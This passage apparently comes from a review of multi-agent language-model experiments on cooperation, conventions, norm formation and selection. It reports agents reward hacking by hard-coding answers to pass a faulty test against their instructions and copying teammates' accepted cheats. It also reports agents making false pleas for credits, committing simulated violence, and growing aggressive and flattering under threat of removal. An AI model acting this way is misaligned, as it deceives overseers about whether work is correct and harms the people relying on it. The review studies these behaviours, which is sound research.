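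This help also depended on how the situation was described. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave resources to another agent 51% of the time when that agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but 15% of the time when it was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Besides the helper, the person who had assigned its work also stood to lose, because the work might miss its deadline.

### Survival pressure in two earlier studies

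Two earlier experiments seem to have conflicting results on whether survival pressure makes agents more cooperative. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai, Yang and colleagues had nine GPT-3.5 agents farm, trade, rob or donate in a world where each needed one unit of food per day. A robbed agent could fight back or submit. If it submitted, the robber became its permanent superior and was expected to protect it. In all four baseline runs, every agent eventually came under a single ruler. The researchers compare this to Thomas Hobbes's social contract, in which people give up freedom in return for security. Across 85 runs, robberies fell from 39.1% of actions before all agents had a single ruler to 3.7% afterwards, while farming rose from 47.7% to 73.7% and attempted trades from 13.2% to 22.8%.

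Much of this order came from the rules. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought its own subordinates with it, so hierarchies could merge but never split. Subordinates could not resist their superior, and according to the prompt, robbing them would bring no extra fame. The prompt had also encouraged the earlier violence by describing the agents as self-centred and including an instruction to rob when they ran out of food.

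The agents did not always end up under a single ruler. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its most probable words, the agents only robbed and resisted. The experiments varied memory and population size but not the food supply, so they can't show that scarcity caused the social contract. No agent ever donated, just as in the baseline competitive setting of *The Energy Society*.

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in *The Hunger Game Debate*. Four leading models of the time debated questions and were told in the prompt that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another language model rated their contributions for boasting, inflammatory language, aggression and flattery. On persuasive essays, the combined score for these behaviours rose from 0.27 in an ordinary debate to 1.18 with this prompt, and factual accuracy fell from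 0.50 to 0.26. The effect was smaller on questions with a definite answer, where the behaviour score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 and the share of correct answers fell from 24% to 20%.

A neutral judge that commented on each round brought the score for the essays down to 0.71 and raised factual accuracy to 0.36. But on the questions with a definite answer, the share of correct answers fell further, to 10%. Ma and colleagues introduced the threat of removal together with the rule allowing only one winner, so we can't tell which made the agents behave worse.

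The two results are compatible because the agents faced different choices. An agent that submitted in Dai and colleagues' world could go on farming and gained some protection, whereas an agent that gave way in the debate lost everything. *The Energy Society* adds a more direct comparison, since the threat of shutdown was the same in both settings and only the goal differed. Survival pressure alone therefore predicts little about cooperation, which also depends on what agents are told to pursue and whether one can survive only at another's expense. Extreme pressure may leave no time for social behaviour. In Pasichnyk's harshest runs, it disappeared as agents searched for food, and games ended within 5 to 12 turns.

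*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the Energy Society researchers, tested agents in repeated social dilemmas. Adding competition between groups raised the overall rate of cooperation, mostly because agents helped members of their own group more.

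## How groups of agents form rules, and which rules they form

In the experiments so far, the researchers mostly made the rules and the agents decided how to act under them, but groups can also develop their own rules. The simplest kind is a convention, such as driving on the left, where the choice hardly matters as long as everyone makes the same one. Nobody gives anything up by following a convention that others already follow, so a group can settle on one much more easily than on a catch limit.

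### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a "naming game". In each game, a program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent can see its own last five games. Its prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a larger group.

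Agents that choose at random match one time in ten, so on average they get 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points per game. Once everyone uses the same letter, each agent gets 100 points per game. Groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested, within about 15 rounds for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more slowly for the older Llama 2. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement at a similar speed.

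Each agent tried to maximise its own score by matching its current partner. None was aiming for a group-wide convention, which puts the result at the third step of the spontaneity scale. It doesn't count as cooperation in the biologists' narrow sense, because no agent gave anything up to help another.

### A preference that no single agent had

The groups favoured some letters over others, even when individual agents did not. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no past games chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference, but all 40 groups of these agents settled on M.

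The bias came from how agents reacted to their first few games. After a match, an agent almost always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched to its partner's. These reactions were nearly the same for both letters until the third game, when agents began to favour M. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent with the letters reversed chose Q only 45% of the time. Agents chose M in 56% of third games, and every match on M made the next one more likely.

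Ashery and colleagues also measured how hard it was to overturn a convention. They started with a group that had agreed on one letter and added "committed" agents that always played the other.

| Model | Lone agents choosing the groups' favourite | Groups (of 40) settling on it | Committed agents needed to overturn the favourite | Committed agents needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
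| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a split of 26 to 14 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.08), so the evidence for a collective bias is good only for the three Llama models. Those results suggest that testing agents one at a time can miss a bias that appears in a group, and Ashery and colleagues argue that developers should also test groups. A preference for M is harmless, and they leave conventions about gender or race to future work.

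### How a minority overturns a convention

The share of committed agents needed ranged from zero to 67% of the group. In similar experiments with people, about 25% was enough. The figures for different models aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 test used a larger group, a shorter memory and a different time limit.

Agents remember only five games, which helps explain how a small group can tip a larger one by consistently playing the new letter. If a share x of an agent's partners use the new letter, playing it earns an average of 100x − 50(1 − x) = 150x − 50 points, and playing the old letter earns 150(1 − x) − 50, so the new letter is better only when x is above one half. Even with only 5 committed agents in a group of 24, an ordinary agent has about a 7% chance that at least three of its last five partners were committed ones. An agent that goes by its memory then switches,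 and becomes one more partner playing the new letter. The models didn't follow this calculation exactly.

Developers could replace a bad convention with a better one by adding a few agents that never give way, but anyone else who can add agents could introduce a harmful one the same way.

### Villagers who write their own fishing rules

Keeping to a catch limit is a social dilemma, unlike keeping to an agreed letter. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* tests whether agents can write such a rule and follow it. The agents play villagers who share a lake. Unlike the agents in GovSim, they are not told how the fish regrow or how effort turns into income.

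The model answers four prompts per villager each round:

1. It chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1. The catch is proportional to the effort multiplied by the remaining stock, so the same effort brings in less as the lake empties.
2. It may fine another villager.
3. It rewrites its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the community.
4. It votes on the proposals, and the winning text goes into everyone's prompt for the next round.

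Each villager eats a fixed amount per round and starves if its savings fall below zero. The lake holds up to 300 fish and regrows logistically. In the harsh version the growth rate is 0.2, so regrowth peaks at 0.2 × 300/4 = 15 fish per round. In the rich version the rate is 0.6 and the peak is 45. A run ends when the lake collapses, when a villager starves, or after 50 rounds. As in Rehm's fishery, a group can therefore fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

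The researchers gave each villager a starting strategy, with lines such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for altruists and "Take as much as you can before others do" for selfish villagers. Each group was entirely altruistic, entirely selfish or half and half.

The prompts asked for a proposal and a vote in every round, so none of this rule-making was spontaneous, but the villagers did decide the content of their rules themselves. Agents in a real evaluation have invented working rules without such a request.

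### How long the villages lasted

As a baseline, the researchers first ran the village with ten simple rule-based agents and no language model. These agents copy successful neighbours. If agent i compares itself with agent k, it adopts k's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−δ(Pₖ − Pᵢ))),

where P is an agent's recent payoff and δ sets how strongly payoffs matter. With equal payoffs, the probability is one half. With δ = 0.5 and a neighbour that earned 4 more, it is 88%. Cooperation among these agents faded faster once the researchers switched off punishment in round 15.

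The language-model agents didn't copy strategies in this way, and the difference matters. They saw the other villagers' efforts and payoffs and could draw their own conclusions when they rewrote their strategies, which can hardly be called imitation.

The researchers ran seven models, with ten runs for each combination of model, lake and share of altruists.

| Villagers | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
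|---|---|---|
| Rule-based agents | All-altruist groups lasted longest | Mixed groups lasted longest |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lasted longer with altruists | Often close to the 50-round limit, especially with selfish villagers |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Lasted longer with altruists | About 30 rounds, whatever the starting strategies |
| Smaller models | Collapsed early, whatever the starting strategies | Often lasted longer with selfish villagers, as altruists sometimes starved |

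Altruism helped where fish were scarce but could be fatal where they were plentiful. An altruist in the rich lake might starve because it didn't catch fish that the lake would have replaced anyway.

In the rich lake, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, compared with 2% for the starting share of altruists. In the harsh lake, the model accounted for only 6%. The contrast between larger and smaller models in the harsh lake is also less certain than it appears in the table, because only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B differed from each other by a statistically significant amount.

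Another problem is that the paper describes the rule-based baseline inconsistently. According to the text, altruists punish more than selfish agents, but in the parameter list they punish much less. The list also sets the cost of punishing at zero, although the text describes punishment as costly to the punisher. If punishing is free, the baseline avoids the usual problem of getting agents to bear the cost of punishing others.

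### Voting helped, and watching the neighbours did not

The researchers tested which part of the system kept villages alive by removing the vote, villagers' access to each other's results, or both, for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B.

| What villagers had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| A vote, but no view of others' results | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |
| A view of others' results, but no vote | 17.6 |
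| Neither | 16.2 |

*The figure for "both" follows from the other three and the overall average of 21.0, assuming equal numbers of runs.*

Seeing others' results helped little on its own, and villages with a vote lasted longer without this information. The difference was clearest in the selfish groups, which lasted 38.2 rounds with the vote alone. The most likely reason is that, in a shrinking fishery, the villager with the highest payoff in a given week is often overfishing, so an agent that learns from its most successful neighbour learns to overfish too.

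Voting didn't help every model. With the vote alone, villages running on GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds on average, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

In sample runs from the rich lake, villages running on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both began by agreeing on a mistaken policy of maximum effort, which they justified as good for the lake. Both learned to set a lower target. The DeepSeek-R1 village had cut its target to 0.6 by round 10, while the GPT-4o village went down to 0.9, then 0.8, and reached 0.6 only in round 30.

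By round 40, the DeepSeek-R1 villagers had adopted a policy requiring everyone to pay part of their income into a common fund for those close to starving. But none of the four prompts gave villagers a way to transfer anything, so the fund could exist only in the text of the policy. A researcher who judged the group by its written rules would have overestimated how much its members helped one another.

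### Laws in the simulated towns

The towns in *Emergence World* had the same gap between law and conduct on a larger scale. Akkil and colleagues gave each town a constitution that residents could amend with 70% of the vote. The prompts listed voting at town halls as a civic duty, so here too the researchers had asked for law-making.

The table compares each model's behaviour in its own town with its behaviour in the mixed town. "False pleas" are cases where a resident begged for credits and claimed to have none, although the town's ledger showed that it had some. "Violations" are punches, thefts and arson.

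| Model | Articles added to the constitution, own town | False pleas, own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 18 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 3 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The mixed town added 15 articles but lost seven of its ten residents. The Gemini town passed its 12 articles but had 683 crimes. Residents could report a crime at the police station, but a report had no effect, so a law worked only if residents chose to obey it.

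In the Claude town, residents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, even though their prompt had specifically asked them not to "simply vote 'for' everything". Akkil and colleagues describe this as rubber-stamping. It may simply be what happens when ten copies of one model vote on a proposal that one of them wrote. The GPT-5-mini residents made proposals, but nobody voted on them before the town died out.

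The Claude town's record of no crimes also needs qualifying. The rules prohibited deception, yet its residents made more verified false pleas than those of any other town, which a count of punches and thefts would have missed. They made more partly because they lived longer. The Grok town lasted only about four days, so its four false pleas amount to a similar daily rate. But the Gemini town kept all its residents for the full 15 days and had only three.

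### Whether good agents learn bad norms

Akkil and colleagues argue that agents absorb the norms of those around them, which they call "normative drift". Their main example is that Claude agents broke the law in the mixed town but not in their own town.

These small numbers are weak evidence for a theory of moral contagion. Residents of the mixed town committed 158 acts of violence, 24 thefts and 55 acts of arson. (The company's overall count of 352 crimes may also include threats.) Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of these 237 acts. The two Claude agents committed three of them in a combined 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three.

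The Grok agents changed much more and in the other direction, from 4.6 violations per 100 actions to 0.4. Perhaps calmer neighbours restrained them. But only three of the ten residents in the mixed town ran on Grok, and each resident had a different role, so the fall may partly reflect the roles of those three.

The roles were far from neutral, and one resident was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". All residents also had a need for influence, which they could satisfy by publishing articles, passing laws, or punching or intimidating others, though they were told that violence was a crime.

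An agent's role can strongly affect its behaviour, but neither its role nor its model is enough to predict what it will do. A later study, *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), rebuilt the town from the published prompts and logs, using a newer Grok model for every resident. Across 26 runs in which crime was rewarded, the resident assigned to create conflict committed 827 of the 917 crimes. In the original mixed-model town, where that resident ran on Gemini, it committed three.

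In three runs of the rebuilt town with identical rules, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33, and between two and seven residents survived. The detailed figures for the original towns come from one run each, so small differences between them, such as three violations against none, could well be luck. Large differences, such as 683 crimes against none, are probably due to the models.

### One accepted cheat

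*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that agents pick up bad norms. Reward hacking means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. About 80% of these agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Suppose, for example, that the task is to add two numbers and the test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. Correct code would fail this test, but an agent could cheat by adding a line that returns 5 for that input. The instructions prohibited this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly.

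In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submitted code. In most versions, an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted code that cheated and rejected honest work.

| What Vaid tested | Number of experiments | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether cheating starts by itself | 2 | 7% of agents cheated alone, and 33% in the first round of team work |
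| Whether a teammate's cheat spreads | 3 | 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, against 4% who saw only honest work |
| Whether rejecting a cheat stops it | 5 | 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat |
| Whether cheating carries over to a new problem | 2 | 70% cheated again, against 32% of those who had seen no cheat |
| Whether it spreads through large networks | 2 | 44% cheated if a neighbour had, against 2% of the rest |
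| Whether warnings stop it | 3 | Warnings worked well before the cheat was accepted, and poorly afterwards |

The rise from 7% to 33% happened before agents had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. So nobody suggested the first cheats, but they depended on agents being told what the system would accept.

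The comparison of 94% with 4% could overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. Some problems may be easier to cheat on than others, and on those an agent is more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one. To control for this, Vaid planted cheats in the record and varied only their number. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate among GPT-5.6 Luna agents from 44% to 96%. The rate among GPT-4.1 agents went up from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra agents, the most resistant of the three, still went from 17% to 58%. These comparisons leave little doubt that the examples themselves made agents more likely to cheat.

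### Permission and method

An accepted cheat suggests to an agent that the group tolerates cheating, and it also shows the agent how to cheat. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Agents copied it most when the label was "accepted", which supports the idea that they respond to apparent tolerance. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the decision cut copying from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still high, and most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", so having a working method must matter as well.

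Agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated on a second problem in the same conversation. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had seen no cheat. The new norm seems to have depended mostly on the text in the agent's context. Clearing that text may be an effective remedy, at least as long as nobody trains a model on it.

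### Cheating in networks of 256

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. One round after the first cheat, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did.

This resembles the naming game, where a few committed agents could tip a group, but here a single agent had an effect against 64 equally stubborn honest ones. The cheating agent had an advantage because a cheat passes the faulty test whatever the others do, whereas an agent in the naming game gains from playing the new letter only if others play it too.

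The gap between 44% and 2% has the same weakness as the gap between 94% and 4%, because some networks worked on problems that may have led to more cheating throughout. Honest neighbours also contributed to cheating. When Vaid showed agents six honest teammates whose code had failed the test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those shown an empty record. Seeing honest attempts fail evidently made some agents look for another way to pass.

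On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. As in the handover test, a norm that had spread widely almost disappeared once the examples were gone.

### When a warning works

Shared messages could also spread honesty. When an honest agent posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, the number of its teammates who cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, where the record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

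Where and when the warning appeared made a large difference. A note in the record, above the honest agent's code, had almost no effect. Despite a warning in the chat, 82% of agents cheated once the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

This is probably the study's most important result for ecological alignment, which relies on an environment that rewards good conduct. Here the reward was the "accepted" label. The faulty test rewarded the wrong thing, and agents followed the reward over both their instructions and an honest colleague. Every agent that copied the cheat was fitting in with its team, but the people who wanted working code lost out. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has also passed hidden tests, which agents can't tailor their answers to.

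Some agents resisted, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

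## What happens to cooperation when successful agents are copied

The cheat in Vaid's networks spread by imitation but disappeared on the next problem. Ecological alignment depends on selection, which is a more lasting process. Selection spreads cooperation only if cooperators do better than agents that let others do the work, which isn't true in the simplest case.

### Why copying success can spread free-riding

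In a public-goods game, each of n agents starts with 1 unit and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The program multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all n agents, including the free-riders that kept their unit. A contributor gets back m/n from its own unit, so it loses 1 − m/n by contributing. With m = 3, the loss is 0.4 units in a group of five and 0.97 in a group of a hundred. Each contribution still raises the group's total payoff by 2 units, regardless of group size.

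Suppose four agents in a group of five contribute. The pot grows to 12 and each agent receives 2.4 from it, so the contributors end up with 2.4 and the free-rider with 3.4. If one contributor then copies the free-rider, contributors end up with 1.8 and free-riders with 2.8. The copying can continue until nobody contributes and everyone has 1, although everyone would have had 3 if all had contributed.

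Within a single group, free-riders always end up exactly 1 ahead of contributors, even if m is larger than n and an agent gains by contributing. With m = 6 in a group of five, an agent gains 0.2 by contributing, but a free-rider in the same group still has 1 more. In a large population that forms groups at random, free-riders are instead ahead by 1 − m/n on average, because each one misses out on its share of what its own unit would have earned.

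### What can make contributing pay

Free-riders can lose their lead if contributors mostly share groups with other contributors. Biologists call this relatedness, since relatives often live together and behave alike. Let r be the increase in the probability that each groupmate contributes when the agent itself is a contributor. Contributing still costs 1 − m/n, but each of the n − 1 groupmates is more likely to add a unit, and each unit brings the agent m/n. Contributing spreads if

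r(n − 1)m/n > 1 − m/n,

which gives r > (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). With m = 3, r has to exceed about 0.17 in a group of five and 0.33 in a group of a hundred.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents interacted on a network while their prompts evolved through copying and mutation over 100 generations. Cooperation lasted, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure, which determined who met whom.

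Repeated meetings protect cooperation in pairs when w ≥ c/b, but the threat to stop helping is poorly targeted in a large group. An agent that stops contributing to punish one free-rider in a group of a hundred also withholds its contribution from the 98 others.

Reputation can sustain cooperation between agents that never meet twice. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that a strategy of helping only agents with a good record can resist free-riders if qb > c, where q is the probability of knowing the record, b is what the recipient gains and c is what the helper gives up. With c = 1 and b = 3, q has to be more than one third. However, agents that help everyone do just as well as those that check records, and if these unconditional helpers become common, free-riders can return. A more stable norm treats refusing to help a free-rider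 as good conduct, so agents need to know whom another agent refused. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) analyses when public gossip can support this kind of cooperation.

Punishment has a similar weakness. In the group of five, a fine of more than 0.4 leaves a free-rider worse off than if it had contributed. But if fining others lowers an agent's own payoff, contributors that leave the fining to others do better than those that do it.

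Contributors can spread if the process copies whole groups according to their earnings, because a group of contributors earns 3 per agent and a group of free-riders earns 1. This can happen even though free-riders earn more than contributors inside each mixed group.

Selection can strongly favour cooperation once such mechanisms are in place. In *CoopEval* (2026), selection raised the frequency of cooperative outcomes to 90–100%.

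### Strategies handed down over ten generations

In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language-model agents would develop such a norm by themselves. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, each started with 10 units. In every round, the agents were paired, and one agent in each pair could give the other any amount. The recipient got double what the donor gave. Agents alternated between giving and receiving for 12 rounds and never met the same partner twice. A donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the agent who received that gift had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

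The prompt told agents to maximise their own units and said that the best-performing half would survive. The six richest agents went on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own. This continued for ten generations.

Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer on average over the generations, those on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those on GPT-4o became poorer in all five runs. In sample strategies from the first and tenth generations, the opening gift rose from 40% to 62% of the donor's units for Claude and fell from 20% to 6% for GPT-4o. When agents could punish, Claude agents did so in 0.06% of encounters and tended to end up richer, while Gemini agents did so in 14% and ended up poorer.

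Even with Claude, cooperation grew in only three of five runs. First-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% on average in those runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a certain level of initial generosity. But if initial generosity had no effect, the two least generous starts would still be the two failures one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence.

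It's also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models may therefore have made the strategies more or less generous simply by rewriting them. Nobody appears to have repeated the donor game with newer models or with a control that would separate this effect from selection.

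*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control in an experiment on arithmetic. Twenty agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's. The agents didn't know the market's rules and received no feedback.

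When the market fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When it charged for tokens instead, average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell to 10%. In the control, where the program removed agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This increase was not statistically significant, but it shows how easily a researcher could mistake the effects of rewriting for those of selection.

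In *The Energy Society*, a higher price per token hardly changed how much the agents wrote. Here, replacing the agents that spent too much cut token use by almost half, so selection can change a population even when its members don't respond to incentives. But accuracy also fell, which suggests that selection can change traits nobody meant to select. An environment that rewards agents for cooperating could likewise favour other traits that tend to accompany cooperation in a particular model.

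### Repeated meetings and rival teams

Cooperation has fared best in studies where the same pairs of agents meet many times. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) extended *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) to newer models. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then turned them into code.

Pairs played 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, it got nothing and the other got 5. The simulation then repeatedly replaced agents in a population of 12 with copies of successful ones until all had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar tested each model with three styles of prompt, for a total of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

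| Starting population | Chance that each move flips | Aggressive takeovers expected without selection | Aggressive takeovers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each attitude | 0 | 33% | 2–27% |
| 4 of each attitude | 10% | 33% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 0 | 67% | 12–65% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 10% | 67% | 52–77% |

Without errors, selection worked against aggression in every combination, even when aggressive agents began as the majority. When agents made errors and the majority began as aggressive, the results were close to what chance would produce. An accidental defection can set off retaliation, so strategies that rely on reciprocity lose much of their advantage.

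GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in this test, whereas GPT-4o had done worst in the donor game. The two experiments used different games, so the results don't show that OpenAI's models became more cooperative.

Rivalry between teams might strengthen the effect of repeated meetings on cooperation. Researchers have proposed that this combination explains why people often cooperate even with strangers. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke tested this idea on three small language models, using two teams of three agents.

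| Version | Qwen3 | Phi-4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays everyone, for a personal score | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Agents play only the other team, for a team score | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Everyone plays everyone, for both scores | 32% | 43% | 55% |

*Figures are the share of moves that were cooperative.*

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined version. In that version, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates, and agents were prompted to raise their team's score. In the team-only version, agents never played a teammate, so cooperating meant giving points to a rival. Agents in the combined version may simply have cooperated more because they had the chance and a reason to help teammates. Cogito cooperated most in the team-only version, but it also did worst on questions about the game, so it may not have understood whom it was helping.

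Tonini and Galke did not copy winners or remove losers, so their experiment concerns rivalry rather than selection. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals, but remained prosocial when it acted on groups.

### Selfish and collective strategies in groups of hundreds

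Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, moved from pairs to groups of up to 256. They asked six models to describe strategies that were either "collective" or "exploitative", without defining either word. The descriptions were then turned into code, giving 512 collective and 512 exploitative strategies per model. Because the strategies are code, they can play without further calls to the model, which makes large groups practical, and people can inspect them before using them.

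The strategies played three social dilemmas, each lasting 20 rounds. In the public-goods game, the program doubles the pot. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 units per round if at least half the group cooperates, and anyone who doesn't cooperate gets 1 extra. In the common-pool game, a cooperator harvests half as much as a defector. The rules give these average totals per agent:

| Game | Everyone cooperates | Nobody cooperates |
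|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 | 20 |
| Collective risk | 40 (50 if exactly half cooperate) | 20 |
| Common pool | 40 | 4 |

The common-pool game is the harshest because a single round in which everyone defects empties the stock for good.

Willis and colleagues first mixed collective and exploitative strategies in different proportions, using one model at a time. In the public-goods game, groups using only Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies earned the minimum payoff. Groups using only DeepSeek-R1's exploitative strategies still did well, because these strategies often cooperated. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, a group did better than an entirely exploitative one only if most users asked for a collective strategy.

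Strategies intended to produce cooperation did not always do so. GPT-5 Mini's strategies failed badly in the collective-risk game with 16 or more players. Some assumed that players would take turns, with even-numbered players cooperating in even rounds, for example, and defected when others didn't follow the schedule. The prompt had ruled out such schedules because the players had no way to agree on one.

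### Users who switch to what pays

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could change both their model and their attitude. In every generation, users played in groups of 4 or 64. The 64 most successful users kept their choices. The other 448 copied someone else, favouring those who had earned more, and one in ten then switched at random. The simulation stopped when 75% of users had the same combination of model and attitude, or after 200 generations.

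| Game | Most common choice, groups of 4 | Possible gain achieved | Most common choice, groups of 64 | Possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Claude, exploitative (100) | 20% | Claude, exploitative (100) | 12% |
| Collective risk | Claude, exploitative (50); GPT, exploitative (50) | 52% | Claude, exploitative (100) | 20% |
| Common pool | Gemini, collective (91); GPT, collective (8); DeepSeek, collective (1) | 73% | Claude, exploitative (98); Gemini, exploitative (2) | 5% |

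*Numbers in brackets are runs out of 100. The possible gain is the difference between the worst and best results for the group.*

Exploitative strategies won in every setting except the common-pool game with groups of four. The payoffs in the public-goods game help explain why group size matters. With m = 2, an agent that contributes one unit loses 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64, after receiving its share of the return.

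In the common-pool game, a group that overharvests earns little. If half of all users choose a collective strategy, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely collective. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 18 quintillion. Entirely collective groups of four can keep their stock healthy, earn far more than other groups and attract imitators. An exploitative agent can never belong to such a group, because any group that includes it is not entirely collective.

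In most settings, however, these "winners" were only the most common choice when the simulations reached their time limit. No simulation with groups of four reached the 75% threshold. With groups of 64, all 100 public-goods runs reached it, after 14 generations on average, but only 20 collective-risk runs and 4 common-pool runs did. The results therefore show the direction of selection more clearly than its eventual endpoint.

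Willis and colleagues also conclude that more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes when agents put individual gain first. This may be partly because newer models follow instructions better. Mistral 7B, an old and small model, wrote nearly the same strategies whether the prompt asked for exploitation or cooperation, so its exploitative agents did less harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the most consistently selfish strategies when asked, but was also the only model whose collective strategies achieved the best possible common-pool result at every group size.

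Reasoning may contribute too. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became free-riders in public-goods games. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, was the most robust of the six in the public-goods game.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes the apparent conflict between this study and the cooperative results from pairs, and leaves it unresolved. The difference between pairs and groups is a likely explanation. An agent can retaliate against a single partner without hurting anyone else, but it can't single out one free-rider in a group of 64. The studies also used different models and methods of copying, so only a direct comparison could confirm this.

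### One group or many

Huynh and colleagues tested selection among five deployed models, which chose each move themselves. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. The group must contribute 120 units in total, so a fair share is 20. If the total falls short, there is a probability p that the players lose everything they kept.

Four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when the risk (p) was zero and there was nothing to prevent. They cooperated mostly by default rather than in response to incentives. Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from mixed groups to calculate which models would spread if agents imitated those with higher payoffs.

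In a population of one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which often skipped the last contribution. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target in 47% of games with selection, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, which nearly always contributed exactly its fair share when playing with copies of itself.

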